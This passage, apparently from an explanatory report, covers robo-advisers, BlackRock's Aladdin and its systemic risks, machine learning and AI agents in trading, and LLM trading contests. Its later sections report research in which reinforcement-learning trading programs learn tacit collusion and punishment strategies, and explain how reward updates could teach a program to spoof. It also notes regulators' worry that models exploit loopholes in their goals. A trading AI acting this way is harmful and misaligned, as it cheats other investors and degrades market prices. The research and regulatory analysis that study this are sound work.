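Robo-advisers struggled to make money from small accounts. According to the filings that D'Acunto and colleagues used, Betterment managed about $12 billion in 2017 for 306,000 customers, an average of $39,000 each. Wealthfront managed about $9 billion for 171,000 customers, or $53,000 each. At a fee of 0.25%, a $39,000 account brings in less than $100 a year, which pays for little advertising and few phone calls.

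Several large banks have given up on robo-advisers. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase closed its service, and Goldman Sachs transferred the accounts of its service for ordinary savers to Betterment. Wealthfront remained independent and listed its shares on Nasdaq in December 2025. Betterment, which began as a cheaper alternative to human advisers, now also runs 401(k) plans (American workplace retirement accounts) and sells custody services to human advisers, as Salinger (2026) described in *For RIA custody, Betterment's platform fees will begin at 0.20%*.

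### How Aladdin works

Aladdin started as a risk tool on a single workstation in BlackRock's one-room office, according to BlackRock's *2025 Annual Report*. The firm wanted to monitor its own investments closely. In 1994 General Electric hired BlackRock to analyse the mortgage portfolio of Kidder, Peabody, an investment bank that GE owned, and BlackRock used Aladdin to do it. BlackRock officially began offering Aladdin to outside clients in 2000, according to Wikipedia's article *Aladdin (BlackRock)*.

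Aladdin combines several jobs that firms often do with separate programs. It records everything a client owns, estimates how much the client could lose, passes orders to the trading desk, and handles the accounting afterwards.

Suppose a pension fund owns $1 billion of bonds and $500 million of stocks. The bonds have a duration of 7, which means that they lose about 7% if interest rates rise by one percentage point. The fund's manager asks what would happen if rates rose by one point and stocks fell 20%. The estimated loss is

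$1,000 million × 7% + $500 million × 20% = $170 million

To limit the estimated loss in such a scenario to $150 million, the manager could sell $100 million of stocks and hold the proceeds in cash. She could also sell some bonds, or decide the scenario is too unlikely to worry about. Real risk models use many more than two factors, and estimate from past data how those factors tend to move together.

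If the manager decides to sell, she can place the order from the same platform. Adroit Trading Technologies (2026) announced in September that clients of both firms would be able to use its execution software from within Aladdin. Her order may therefore pass through two companies' systems before it reaches a broker.

A robo-adviser has much more autonomy than Aladdin. It keeps rebalancing a client's account even if she forgets about it for a year. Aladdin would keep calculating risks without the portfolio managers who use it, but it wouldn't choose new investments. Even so, far more money depends on whether Aladdin's figures are right.

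### What "assets on the platform" means

Aladdin is used by BlackRock itself and by other asset managers, insurers, pension funds, banks and government bodies. InvestmentNews' *BlackRock expands risk analytics tool to wealth managers overseeing billions in assets* (2018) reported that the wealth-management arms of Morgan Stanley and UBS had also signed up. BlackRock's *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports $2.0 billion in revenue from technology services and subscriptions, mostly from Aladdin, or about 8% of the company's total revenue.

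People often describe Aladdin's influence with a figure in the tens of trillions of dollars, but these figures can measure different things. Markets Media's *BlackRock Pushes Aladdin* (September 2017) reported BlackRock's figure of $18 trillion for more than 85 asset managers. A Financial Times article from about the same time, which DPN reposted as *BlackRock bets on Aladdin as genie of growth*, gave about $20 trillion for 85 clients. The first figure counts money that clients managed on the platform, while the second counts the clients' total assets. An insurer with $500 billion that uses Aladdin only for $200 billion of bonds would add $200 billion to the first and $500 billion to the second.

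Either total could also include the same money twice. If a pension fund uses Aladdin and hires an outside manager who also uses it, both may have the same $10 billion in their records.

The latest traceable total for assets on Aladdin is from early 2020, when the Financial Times reported that they had passed $20 trillion, according to Finadium's summary of the article. BlackRock gives no total in the 2025 filing's description of its technology business. Any current figure is therefore a guess, though strong sales and years of rising markets make it likely that the total is now higher.

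BlackRock's assets under management, the money it has been hired to invest, reached $15.3 trillion in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets* (2026). This total excludes assets for which BlackRock only supplies risk management, such as client assets on Aladdin for which it has been hired to supply the software.

### The same mistake in many portfolios

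One worry about Aladdin is that its users will all make the same error. Suppose 100 managers each estimate how much a type of mortgage bond would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point, and each estimate is typically 3 points off. If they use separate models with unrelated errors, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only 0.3 points, because the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. If they all use one model, the average will typically be off by 3 points. If the bonds then lose 8% when the model predicted 5%, all 100 managers will find out on the same day that they have taken too much risk, and many may sell.

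The contrast is less sharp in practice because separate models aren't really independent. Their builders use similar data and theories, which is partly why quantitative funds lost money together in August 2007. A large platform also has the resources to check its models more thoroughly than a small firm could. Shared software might therefore make errors rarer but more widespread.

BlackRock responds that clients make their own decisions. Its terms state that Aladdin users "undertake sole responsibility and liability for investment or other decisions" based on the platform's calculations, and that nobody should treat those calculations as investment advice. BlackRock also points out that the results depend partly on what users enter. Jody Kochansky, who ran the product at the time, dismissed the concern when the Financial Times raised it in 2017.

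This is a good reply to anyone who thinks BlackRock controls all the money on Aladdin. Two clients can act differently on the same $170 million estimate, because one is a pension fund that can wait 30 years and the other has to repay investors next week. It is a weaker reply to the worry about shared errors, because managers who decide independently can still err in the same direction if they all start from the same wrong estimate.

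There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. A good test would compare the trades of firms before and after they adopted Aladdin with those of similar firms that didn't, especially on days when the platform's risk estimates jumped, but few outsiders have the data. Studies of the stock market could also easily miss the effect, because most positions on the platform are in bonds, where trading is harder to follow than in shares.

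### If the platform stops working

The other worry is an outage. The Financial Times' *BlackRock's black box* (2020) described fears that Aladdin could become a chokepoint if a cyber attack, a bad line of code or a crisis at BlackRock disrupted it. This would be nearly the opposite of Knight's failure, because managers would be unable to send orders. If the outage lasted an hour, they could phone their brokers. After several days, they might not know exactly what they owned, and could struggle to sell enough to repay investors withdrawing their money.

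The FCA examined how ten asset managers used systems of this kind, not only Aladdin. *Asset management portfolio tools* (2020) reported problems in the firms' processes and controls, particularly in how they oversaw risk models and planned for emergencies. According to JD Supra, firms hadn't properly considered how they would handle outages of different lengths, and some had unexpected problems during software updates. The FCA warned that the failure of a large system "could cause serious consumer harm" or even "damage market integrity".

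WealthBriefing's *FCA assesses asset managers' use of portfolio and risk management tools* reports that many firms said they had chosen their risk models partly because investment consultants expected them to. The FCA inferred that these firms weren't always fully committed to using the models. Pressure from consultants would push firms towards the same few products. But a manager who buys a risk model to please consultants may pay little attention to it, which makes the model less useful but also reduces the danger from an error shared across firms.

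Jon Little, a former fund executive at the bank BNY Mellon, complained to the Financial Times in 2020 that regulators seemed reluctant to supervise providers like Aladdin directly. The FCA's review put most of the responsibility on the asset managers. That works for some problems, since a manager can plan for outages and question a risk estimate, but a single manager can do much less about how many of its competitors use the same system. The FCA has since labelled the review historical, so it is better evidence of how firms behaved in 2020 than of how they behave now.

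### AI on Aladdin

According to Microsoft, BlackRock began adding generative AI to the platform's products in 2023 with eFront Copilot, an assistant for private investments, and later gave clients a more general assistant, Aladdin Copilot. In autumn 2025 it launched Auto Commentary, which drafts explanations of a client's portfolio for financial advisers. Morgan Stanley was the first to use it (InvestmentNews, *BlackRock debuts AI-powered commentary tool for advisors*, 2025). BlackRock's *The AI-Enabled Advisor* describes an earlier system without large language models as "clunky, brittle, and incredibly hard to scale". The company developed the new version inside its secure production systems, with real data, and worked with its risk and legal staff on guardrails.

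These functions can affect what people notice, even though they don't choose investments. An adviser who once read a page of risk figures may now read three sentences about them. If those sentences leave out the largest risk, the adviser will get the wrong idea even when the figures are correct.

BlackRock seems aware of a related problem. In September 2026, an Aladdin executive said the team was spending a lot of time on semantics before using AI for more tasks (Natale, 2026, *BlackRock Aladdin prioritizing semantic layer for agentic AI*). A semantic layer is a set of agreed definitions that software can look up. A fund's "exposure" to a company might mean only its shares, or it might include the company's bonds and whatever the fund owns through other funds. An experienced analyst would know which one a colleague meant, or ask. An AI agent without clear definitions could pick the wrong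 meaning and give a confident answer.

BlackRock's own investors have gone further than these client tools. Their research platform, Asimov, uses specialised AI agents to research companies and monitor new information, according to QCon San Francisco's *Inside Asimov* (2026), the outline of a conference talk in November. The outline describes agents supporting people's research and doesn't mention them placing trades. In BlackRock's *The Way Forward*, a speaker predicts that AI will transform investment workflows but wants to keep a "human in the loop" and fixed control points. Microsoft, which works with BlackRock on these tools, expects agents eventually to "automate approved actions on behalf of users". In the pension fund example, an agent might then find the $170 million risk, propose selling $100 million of stocks, and place the orders once the manager agreed. She would still make the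 final decision, but she might never see the alternatives the agent had rejected.

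## Machine learning in execution and in investment decisions

BlackRock's Asimov agents research companies but leave the buying to people, and most language-model AI in professional investing has a similar limit. Machine learning more broadly, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one a programmer wrote, has gone further. Trading firms have used it for years, and how much it decides depends on where in the investment process they use it.

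### From research to positions

Research support is the furthest from the market, since a person reads the output and decides what to do about it. JPMorgan Chase signed up 200,000 staff to its in-house language-model tool within eight months of its release in 2024, and Morgan Stanley built an assistant that searches tens of thousands of the bank's own reports, according to Sisodia's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). In a survey by France's markets regulator, 83% of the 106 uses that firms reported were internal, according to Crowdfund Insider's *France* (2026).

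A firm can also feed a learned forecast into a program that otherwise runs on hand-written rules. For example, an algorithm that sells 500,000 shares on a volume-weighted schedule sells 150,000 in the first hour if that hour usually has 30% of the day's trading. A learned model that also considers overnight news might raise the estimate to 36%, and the algorithm would then sell 180,000 under the same rules.

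Models used for execution and order routing choose, for example, which exchange to use or how to split an order, but a model makes the investment decision only if it chooses the positions.

Forecasting a price is hard to separate from choosing a position. Suppose a market maker's program has one hand-written rule, to buy whenever the forecast price a second from now is at least 0.2 cents above the best offer. The forecast then determines every purchase. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, encountered this problem when it surveyed and interviewed several high-frequency firms in 2022. Its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* explains that a firm might say it doesn't use machine learning in its trading and still use a learned model to set a price or a volatility in its algorithms.

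### What trading firms report

Several firms in the AFM's 2022 study used machine learning on a large scale, mainly to predict prices from order book activity. Their models did not use companies' earnings or prospects. The regulator found no firms using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which order to send, though some firms thought they might adopt it soon.

The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, surveyed firms in 2025, and 323 replied. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (AFM, 2026) reports that roughly 45 of them used machine learning and that, by early 2025, 13 of those said they used reinforcement learning. The survey doesn't establish that those 13 let such a model place orders. Of the 36 proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, 26 used AI or planned to within a year. About 60% to 65% of those 26 used it to tune their algorithms,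 improve strategies or predict prices. Other firms mostly used AI to gather information.

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, published *AI in Trading* in February 2026. The review found that AI is mostly used in small modules of larger trading systems, and that the most commonly cited use is forecasting and estimating liquidity. In one illustrative case, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news into signals, and reinforcement learning to adjust its prices and execute its trades. The language model is several steps away from the market because it is too slow. Every order then has to pass limits on price, size and position that don't use AI.

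The FMSB was not aware of any firm using generative AI to trade directly, and it found no trading AI operating with full autonomy. Its evidence comes from discussions with its members and includes no count of firms or systems. Lambert (2026) reports in *AI in Markets* that the working group's chair runs electronic trading teams at Bank of America. Members also have an interest in the review's conclusion that existing rules are broadly adequate. The finding is still plausible for large dealers, but it doesn't extend to small investors, whose brokers began offering AI agents a few months later.

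"Full autonomy" is also a demanding standard. Under the FMSB's approach, a market-making program that trades thousands of times an hour without asking for approval still counts as supervised, because traders watch it and can step in. Hardly anything in wholesale markets is autonomous by that standard. If autonomy instead means that a person doesn't approve each purchase, machine learning has for years helped make autonomous decisions about what high-frequency firms own, although they own it very briefly.

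### What banks and funds report

Surveys of the wider industry give much lower figures. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 firms, 55% of reported AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is a poor guide to trading because 87 of the 118 respondents were banks or insurers, and the most common area of use was operations and IT.

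The two regulators published a follow-up survey of 196 firms on 26 October 2026, and 105 of the firms answered the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 2% had broadly autonomous ones, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). No more than 9% used agents for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or expected to within the next year.

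The 2% figures for autonomy in 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms (about two firms). The newer survey's question was also specifically about agents, so a firm whose algorithms trade on learned price forecasts could truthfully answer that it has no agent executing trades.

Some of the largest financial firms are equally cautious. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article from November, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades by itself.

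An ESMA study of February 2025 concluded that few EU investment funds had deeply changed their investment strategies because of AI, and that managers mainly use the new tools to support human decisions, according to Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds*. Bagattini (2024) cited a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 14% of managers saw AI as a key part of their investment process, and few reported fully automating their machine-learning models.

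ESMA relied on funds' own statements, which can understate or overstate their use of AI. In an earlier ESMA study, fewer than 0.2% of the EU's mainstream retail funds said that they used AI, and Investment Officer suggested that some firms might not disclose it because they worry about their reputation. Counting words in prospectuses can overstate use. In slides published by the European Central Bank, Wong (2025) describes a search for terms such as "machine learning", "decision tree" and "swarm", which found 16,529 funds. Wong treats these only as suspected users, which is sensible because a prospectus may mention AI just because the fund buys shares in AI companies.

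The surveys support a rough ordering of how widely learned models are used. Their forecasts are common in fast trading and fairly common as inputs to execution, but funds that leave long-term holdings to a learned model are rare. Even taken together, the surveys don't show what percentage of the world's savings learned models manage.

### Why execution came first

Machine learning is most advanced in securities trading, which adopted algorithms early, according to Ebert's *Machine learning in financial markets*. Within investment firms, learned models spread much faster among traders than among portfolio managers, probably because traders get more feedback on their decisions, more than because trading had a head start.

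Suppose a broker wants to test whether a machine-learning order router beats its old one. The cost of an order typically varies by 2 cents a share for reasons unrelated to the router, and the new router saves 0.1 cents a share on average. If the broker randomly assigns 3,200 orders to each router, the saving will be about two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broker with 10,000 orders a day could finish the test in one day. If the new router is instead worse by the same amount, sending it 3,200 orders of 100 shares costs an extra $320.

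A pension fund can't test its choice of stocks like this. It might hold a position for a year and get one result, which depends mostly on things nobody could have predicted. For a weak forecast, the number of independent observations needed to tell skill from luck is roughly

*n* = 4 ÷ *R*²

where *R*² is the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains. If that share is 0.4%, the forecaster needs 1,000 observations.

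| Forecast horizon | Time to collect 1,000 observations |
|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes |
| One minute | 2.6 trading days |
| One day | 4 years |
| One month | 83 years |

The table overstates the advantage of short horizons, because what happens in one second is related to what happened in the last. Forecasters can also study thousands of stocks at once, which reduces the time needed to collect enough data at long horizons. But stocks tend to rise and fall together, so 3,000 stocks provide far fewer than 3,000 independent observations a month.

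Long-horizon patterns also change while researchers are collecting the data. The average daily return of Khandani and Lo's reversal strategy fell by about 90% between 1995 and 2007. A model trained on the earlier years would have learned a real pattern but predicted about ten times the return it actually produced in 2007.

Execution data isn't always good either. A corporate bond that trades twice a week, for example, gives a model very little to learn from. Barnes, in *Trading*, reports from a 2022 conference that data quality typically limits machine learning to certain asset classes.

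### Can learned models forecast returns?

The 0.4% in the example is realistic. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared forecasting methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016, using 94 characteristics of each company. It tested each method on years not used to train it. The best neural network explained about 0.4% of the variation in individual stocks' monthly returns.

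Even so small an edge is useful when it is repeated across many stocks. The researchers simulated a portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, weighting companies by size. Its yearly return was 1.35 times its volatility when a neural network made the forecasts, compared with 0.61 times for a simple regression on three characteristics. The most useful predictors were familiar ones, such as recent price trends, liquidity and volatility. Much of the improvement came from letting predictors interact, so that the same price trend could lead to different forecasts for a volatile stock and a calm one.

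The ratio of 1.35 is about four times the 0.34 that Harvey and colleagues found for real systematic equity funds, though the comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ. The simulated portfolio paid no trading costs or fees and didn't have to compete with other investors using the same forecasts, so a real fund's ratio would probably be much lower. The study is good evidence that learned models can combine known signals better than simple regressions do, but weaker evidence of how much money an investor would have made.

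Researchers disagree more sharply about whether very large models forecast better. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued that they do, even when a model has far more parameters than observations. One of their models turned 15 predictors of the US stock market into 12,000 variables and trained on only 12 months of returns at a time. Traditional statistical theory predicts that such a model will memorise noise, but in their tests it timed the market fairly well.

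*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) offered a simpler explanation. With so many variables and so few months of data, the model's forecast becomes a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns. Months when conditions resembled today's get more weight, and these are mostly the latest months because conditions change slowly. The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen, and it makes smaller bets when conditions are volatile. An investor could follow that rule without machine learning, and it happened to work well in the historical data.

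Nagel's argument is convincing for this example, but it doesn't show that large models fail in general. They are more likely to succeed when they have more data to learn from, as with thousands of individual stocks or the text of company reports.

Forecasts that language models make from text are hard to test for a different reason. A model trained on documents up to 2024 may have read about what happened to a company in 2019, so testing its forecasts for 2019 proves little. Results can also be hard to replicate. A widely discussed University of Chicago paper on language models that analyse financial statements was withdrawn after one of its authors reported problems replicating it, so Sisodia excludes its findings.

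### Funds that credit their models

A few firms say learned models choose their positions. Voleon, founded in California in 2007, has always described itself as a machine-learning investment firm. In 2024 Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund managers, launched a fund with about $2 billion from its AIA Labs unit, and said the fund's decisions were based mainly on machine learning. Man Group said in 2025 that it was using AI agents to propose, code and test trading signals, which its researchers then reviewed.

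Bridgewater's description and the Financial Times report that the firm doesn't let AI decide trades by itself could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. A model might produce nearly all of a fund's positions while a person keeps the right to reject them, or the newspaper might have asked only about language-model agents. If staff approve 99% of a model's recommendations unchanged, the model is making most of the decisions, whatever the firm calls the arrangement. Outsiders would need the rejection rate to know how much the model decides, and firms have little reason to publish it.

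Man Group's agents work at an earlier stage, helping to invent signals, and people decide which ones to trade. This could still change a portfolio a great deal, but testing many signals carries a well-known risk of false positives. If agents test 1,000 worthless signals, about 25 will look profitable by chance at the two-standard-error threshold, while a human team that tests 40 would expect one. Reviewers who see only the successful signals need to know how many were tested.

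These are companies' accounts of their own methods, and even a good return wouldn't confirm them. A fund's profit might come from its models, low trading costs, or a rising market. ESMA's earlier study found that AI-related funds did not outperform traditional ones, Investment Officer reported. That comparison can't settle whether AI improves returns, because it depends on which funds advertise their use of AI, and the firms with the best models may be the least likely to do so.

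### Trading contests between language models

Live contests avoid one problem with historical tests, since no model can have read about next week's prices. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies without human help. The models received identical instructions and market data. The first season of the contest, called Alpha Arena, lasted 17 days, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

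| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. ForkLog noted that the contest's website showed somewhat worse figures than those above. By either set of figures, the six models together lost about 30% of their money.

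The ranking could easily have been different, and DeepSeek would have looked like a very skilled trader if the contest had ended at the halfway point. After nine days it was up 120%, with $22,031, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. It then lost more than half of that in about a week.

Chance alone could also explain Qwen's win. The six results had a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six traders with no skill had results that varied this much around zero, the best of them would gain about 44% on average, twice Qwen's gain. Even a very good trader, whose average yearly profit equals its yearly volatility, would have only a 59% chance of being ahead after 17 days. Such a trader would need about four years for its average return to be two standard errors above zero.

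A 2026 test at the University of Hong Kong ran for six weeks, which raises that trader's chance of a profit to only 63%. The models again devised their own strategies. Qwen gained nearly 10%, GPT roughly broke even, and DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Qwen led both contests, but at least ten models took part in the second, so the same name would come first again by luck about one time in ten, and the model versions had changed between contests. DeepSeek fell from second place to last, which suggests that the first ranking had little predictive value.

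According to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), Nof1 says it wants to observe how models behave with real money, not promote a trading tool. A six-week contest is long enough to show whether a model borrows recklessly, ignores its own plan or trades too much, but too short to show whether it can predict prices. In the Hong Kong test, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, enough for even small trading costs to add up to a serious loss.

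## Market manipulation and collusion learned by trading systems

Each model in Nof1's contest had $10,000, too little to move prices, so it could profit only by forecasting them. A larger trader can also profit by distorting prices or by avoiding competition with its rivals. The law forbids many ways of doing this, but a program told only to make money is rewarded equally for legal and illegal profit.

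Spoofing, as in Navinder Sarao's case, uses orders the trader intends to cancel. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares and the best bid is $10.00. She enters a large buy order just below that price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids to $10.02. She sells her shares for an extra $20 and cancels the buy order.

Collusion means that rivals hold back from competing so that they all earn more. Members of a cartel agree to do this, but in tacit collusion each rival holds back without an agreement, because competing harder would provoke the others. In the 1990s, for example, economists asked whether Nasdaq's market makers were implicitly colluding when they avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar. If every market maker sticks to even eighths, the gap between buying and selling prices can't be narrower than 25 cents.

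### Learning from rewards

In Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every action, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just made + *ρ* × best estimate in the next situation)

Here *α* is the weight on the latest result, and *ρ* is the weight on future profits. If *α* is 0.01, a result $100 above the old estimate raises the estimate by $1. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random in case another action's estimate is too low. These random choices become rarer as training goes on.

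The last term in the formula could lead such a program to spoof. A large buy order earns nothing by itself, but if it tends to raise the price at which shares then sell, the update credits the order with part of the later profit. The program can learn this without any concept of deception, but only if other traders react to its orders, in a live market or a simulator. A program that trains only on recorded prices can't learn to spoof this way, because its orders don't change those prices.

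### A market with two learning traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the most detailed study of learned collusion in securities trading. It simulates a market where, in each round, a new asset trades and then pays out its true value. Two informed traders know that value in advance. "Noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A third group ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of mispricing the asset.

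Suppose the asset is usually worth $10, the informed traders know it is worth $11 this time, and every 500 units they buy raise the price by $1. These figures roughly match one of the study's main settings.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | $10.67 | $55.56 | $55.56 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 125 | $10.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
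| Only B holds back | 188 | 125 | $10.63 | $70.31 | $46.88 |

Both traders do better if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Economists normally expect this temptation to make them compete, unless something deters them.

The researchers replaced both informed traders with separate Q-learning programs. Each saw the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, and chose from 15 order sizes, so its table had 46,500 entries. The programs could not communicate and had no information about whom they were trading against. The researchers ran 1,000 separate simulations of each market and scored the results with

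score = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A collusion score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise trading, the programs averaged about 0.75. Collusion raised their profits by only about 10%, because even a perfect cartel of two would earn just 12.5% more than two traders who compete.

### Collusion through punishment

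In the quiet market, the programs learned to place small orders and to punish each other with large ones after a sharp price move. At first, both chose order sizes at random, and large orders earned the most. As random choices became rarer, both kept placing large orders, which moved the price against them and lowered their profit estimates for large orders. Eventually, small orders had the higher estimate in rounds that followed a moderate price move. Both programs then placed small orders, which kept the next price move moderate, so they continued to place them. After a sharp price move, large orders still had the higher estimate, and both programs went back to them for a round or two.

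That return to large orders is the punishment. In the example above, abandoning the collusion gains a trader $7.81 once, and each later round of competition costs it $6.94. One such round isn't quite enough to deter it, but two are if the trader puts enough weight on future profits. The programs did collude less when the researchers reduced that weight, *ρ*.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They forced one trained program to place an oversized order for a single round. That program earned more in that round at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected outside orders. Orders equal to 0.25% of a program's typical order did not change how the programs traded, but orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similar punishment, as a threshold rule would predict.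 When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the score fell to zero.

### Collusion through a shared learning error

Heavy noise trading makes punishment unworkable, because a sharp price move reveals little about what the other informed trader did. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, which the paper attributes to a bias in how they learn.

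Suppose a large order earns $56 on average and a small one earns $55, and the program has estimated both correctly. A large order then loses $144 through bad luck, $200 worse than average. With an *α* of 0.01 and no weight on the future, the estimate for large orders drops to $54. The program switches to small orders and rarely places the large ones that would correct its estimate. If the trade had instead been $200 better than average, the estimate would have risen to $58. The program would have kept placing large orders, and their results would have brought the estimate back towards $56.

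Bad luck therefore tends to have a more lasting effect than good luck on what the program learns. Noise affects large orders most, so the program abandons them too readily. If both programs make this mistake, they both place smaller orders and profit. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

| | Punishment | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Heavy noise trading, or few investors who ignore news |
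| Effect of more noise | Weakens collusion | Strengthens collusion |
| Effect of more weight on future profits | Strengthens collusion | Very little |
| Effect of more informed traders | Weakens collusion | Weakens collusion |
| Response when one trader breaks ranks | Both trade aggressively | None |

### What it costs everyone else

Either kind of collusion makes prices less accurate. In the example, an asset worth $11 trades at $10.67 when the informed traders compete and at $10.50 when they act as a cartel, because the cartel's smaller orders put less of the traders' information into the price. The market also becomes less liquid, in the sense that a larger share of any unexpected order ends up in the market maker's inventory.

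In the quiet market, the two programs together earned about 108 per round, in the model's units, and the investors who ignored news lost the same amount. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion. If collusion raised the programs' profits by about 10%, the same investors would have lost about 98 to better-informed traders who competed with each other. With heavier noise trading, the investors who ignored news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With heavier noise still, the investors who ignored news made a small profit, and the noise traders bore all the losses.

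The potential damage from collusion grows with the number of informed traders, because competition among many traders leaves them less profit than competition between two. A perfect cartel of nine would earn about 2.8 times what nine competitors earn, according to the model's formulas. But the programs moved further from the cartel result as their number increased, so the simulations provide no evidence that large groups would come close to it.

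### How far to trust the simulations

A high score does not by itself show that a program has learned to collude, because the 15 order sizes ran only from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive amount. In the example above, two programs that picked at random from such a set of sizes would earn about $60.29 each, a score of 0.68.

The menu can't explain the result in the quiet market, because the researchers also tested programs without the previous price, and these had the same menu and scored zero. The noisy market is harder to interpret, because the programs earned about as much there as in the quiet market, which is not far above what random choice would give. Profits rose with the amount of noise, as the learning-error explanation predicts, but they could also rise if noise prevented the programs from learning much. A menu that also included much larger orders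 would help separate the two explanations, since a program that picked from it at random would often trade too aggressively. The evidence for learned punishment is considerably stronger than the evidence for learning error.

Another objection is that learning took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during normal US trading hours, that would take about 3.4 to 8,500 years. Even at a thousand rounds per second, the slowest case would take more than eight years, and the market would have changed long before then.

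Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't need to train in live markets. They say hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets first, and one of the researchers' own experiments took at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. This answers the objection about time, but the two programs in their experiment learned together, each adjusting to the other. A firm's private simulator contains its guesses about competitors rather than the competitors' actual programs, so it is unclear whether programs trained in two such simulators would collude when trading against each other in a real market.

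The simulated traders are also much simpler than real ones. The researchers defend their use of Q-learning on the grounds that many advanced methods build on it, and they report that punishment became more effective when the programs had longer memories. Their results also held across a wide range of learning settings and when the market maker used Q-learning too. A bigger problem is probably that the simulation reveals every asset's true value at the end of the round, which lets a program judge whether the last price moved too far. This is realistic for an expiring option but not for shares, whose true value is never revealed.

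The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. The researchers define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown has a point about ordinary usage, particularly for the learning error, which the researchers accept some earlier work wouldn't count as collusion. But investors on the other side of the trades get the same worse prices whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

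The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept and don't offer a proven case from a real market, where collusion would be harder to recognise. They could calculate the competitive profit because they built the market, but a regulator looking at a real firm's high profits can't easily tell collusion from skill.

Reinforcement learning has at least reached real trading, since the SEC has approved an order type on Nasdaq that uses it.

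### Intent without anyone who intended it

Many manipulation offences require intent, and intent is nearly all that separates spoofing from legitimate trading. Market makers cancel huge numbers of orders as prices change, so cancelling an order after a second may be proper. Investigators can look for evidence of a human trader's intent in messages or testimony, but with a learned strategy they might find only a table of estimates and a programmer who never thought about spoofing.

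Competition law has a similar gap. According to Dou and colleagues, US enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and programs that independently learn to collude produce neither. They add that the line between illegal and useful communication is already hard to draw in financial markets.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study from April by the Dutch regulator AFM, states that firms remain "fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems", including self-learning ones. It says firms should have measures to stop their models from exploiting loopholes in the models' goals or limits. Fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread, but the AFM wants accountability standards in place before firms use such agents at scale. It suggests that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company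 legally answerable for it. An agent created by another agent would inherit that agent's regulatory status, so a firm couldn't avoid responsibility by having one program launch another.

The AFM also worries about people who manipulate trading programs by corrupting the information they use. In April 2025, a false post about a pause in US tariffs, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, helped swing the S&P 500 from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain within minutes. The ban in Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation already extends to "any other behaviour", but the AFM thinks it may need reinterpretation to cover poisoned data and misinformation of this kind.

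### Teaching a program the rules

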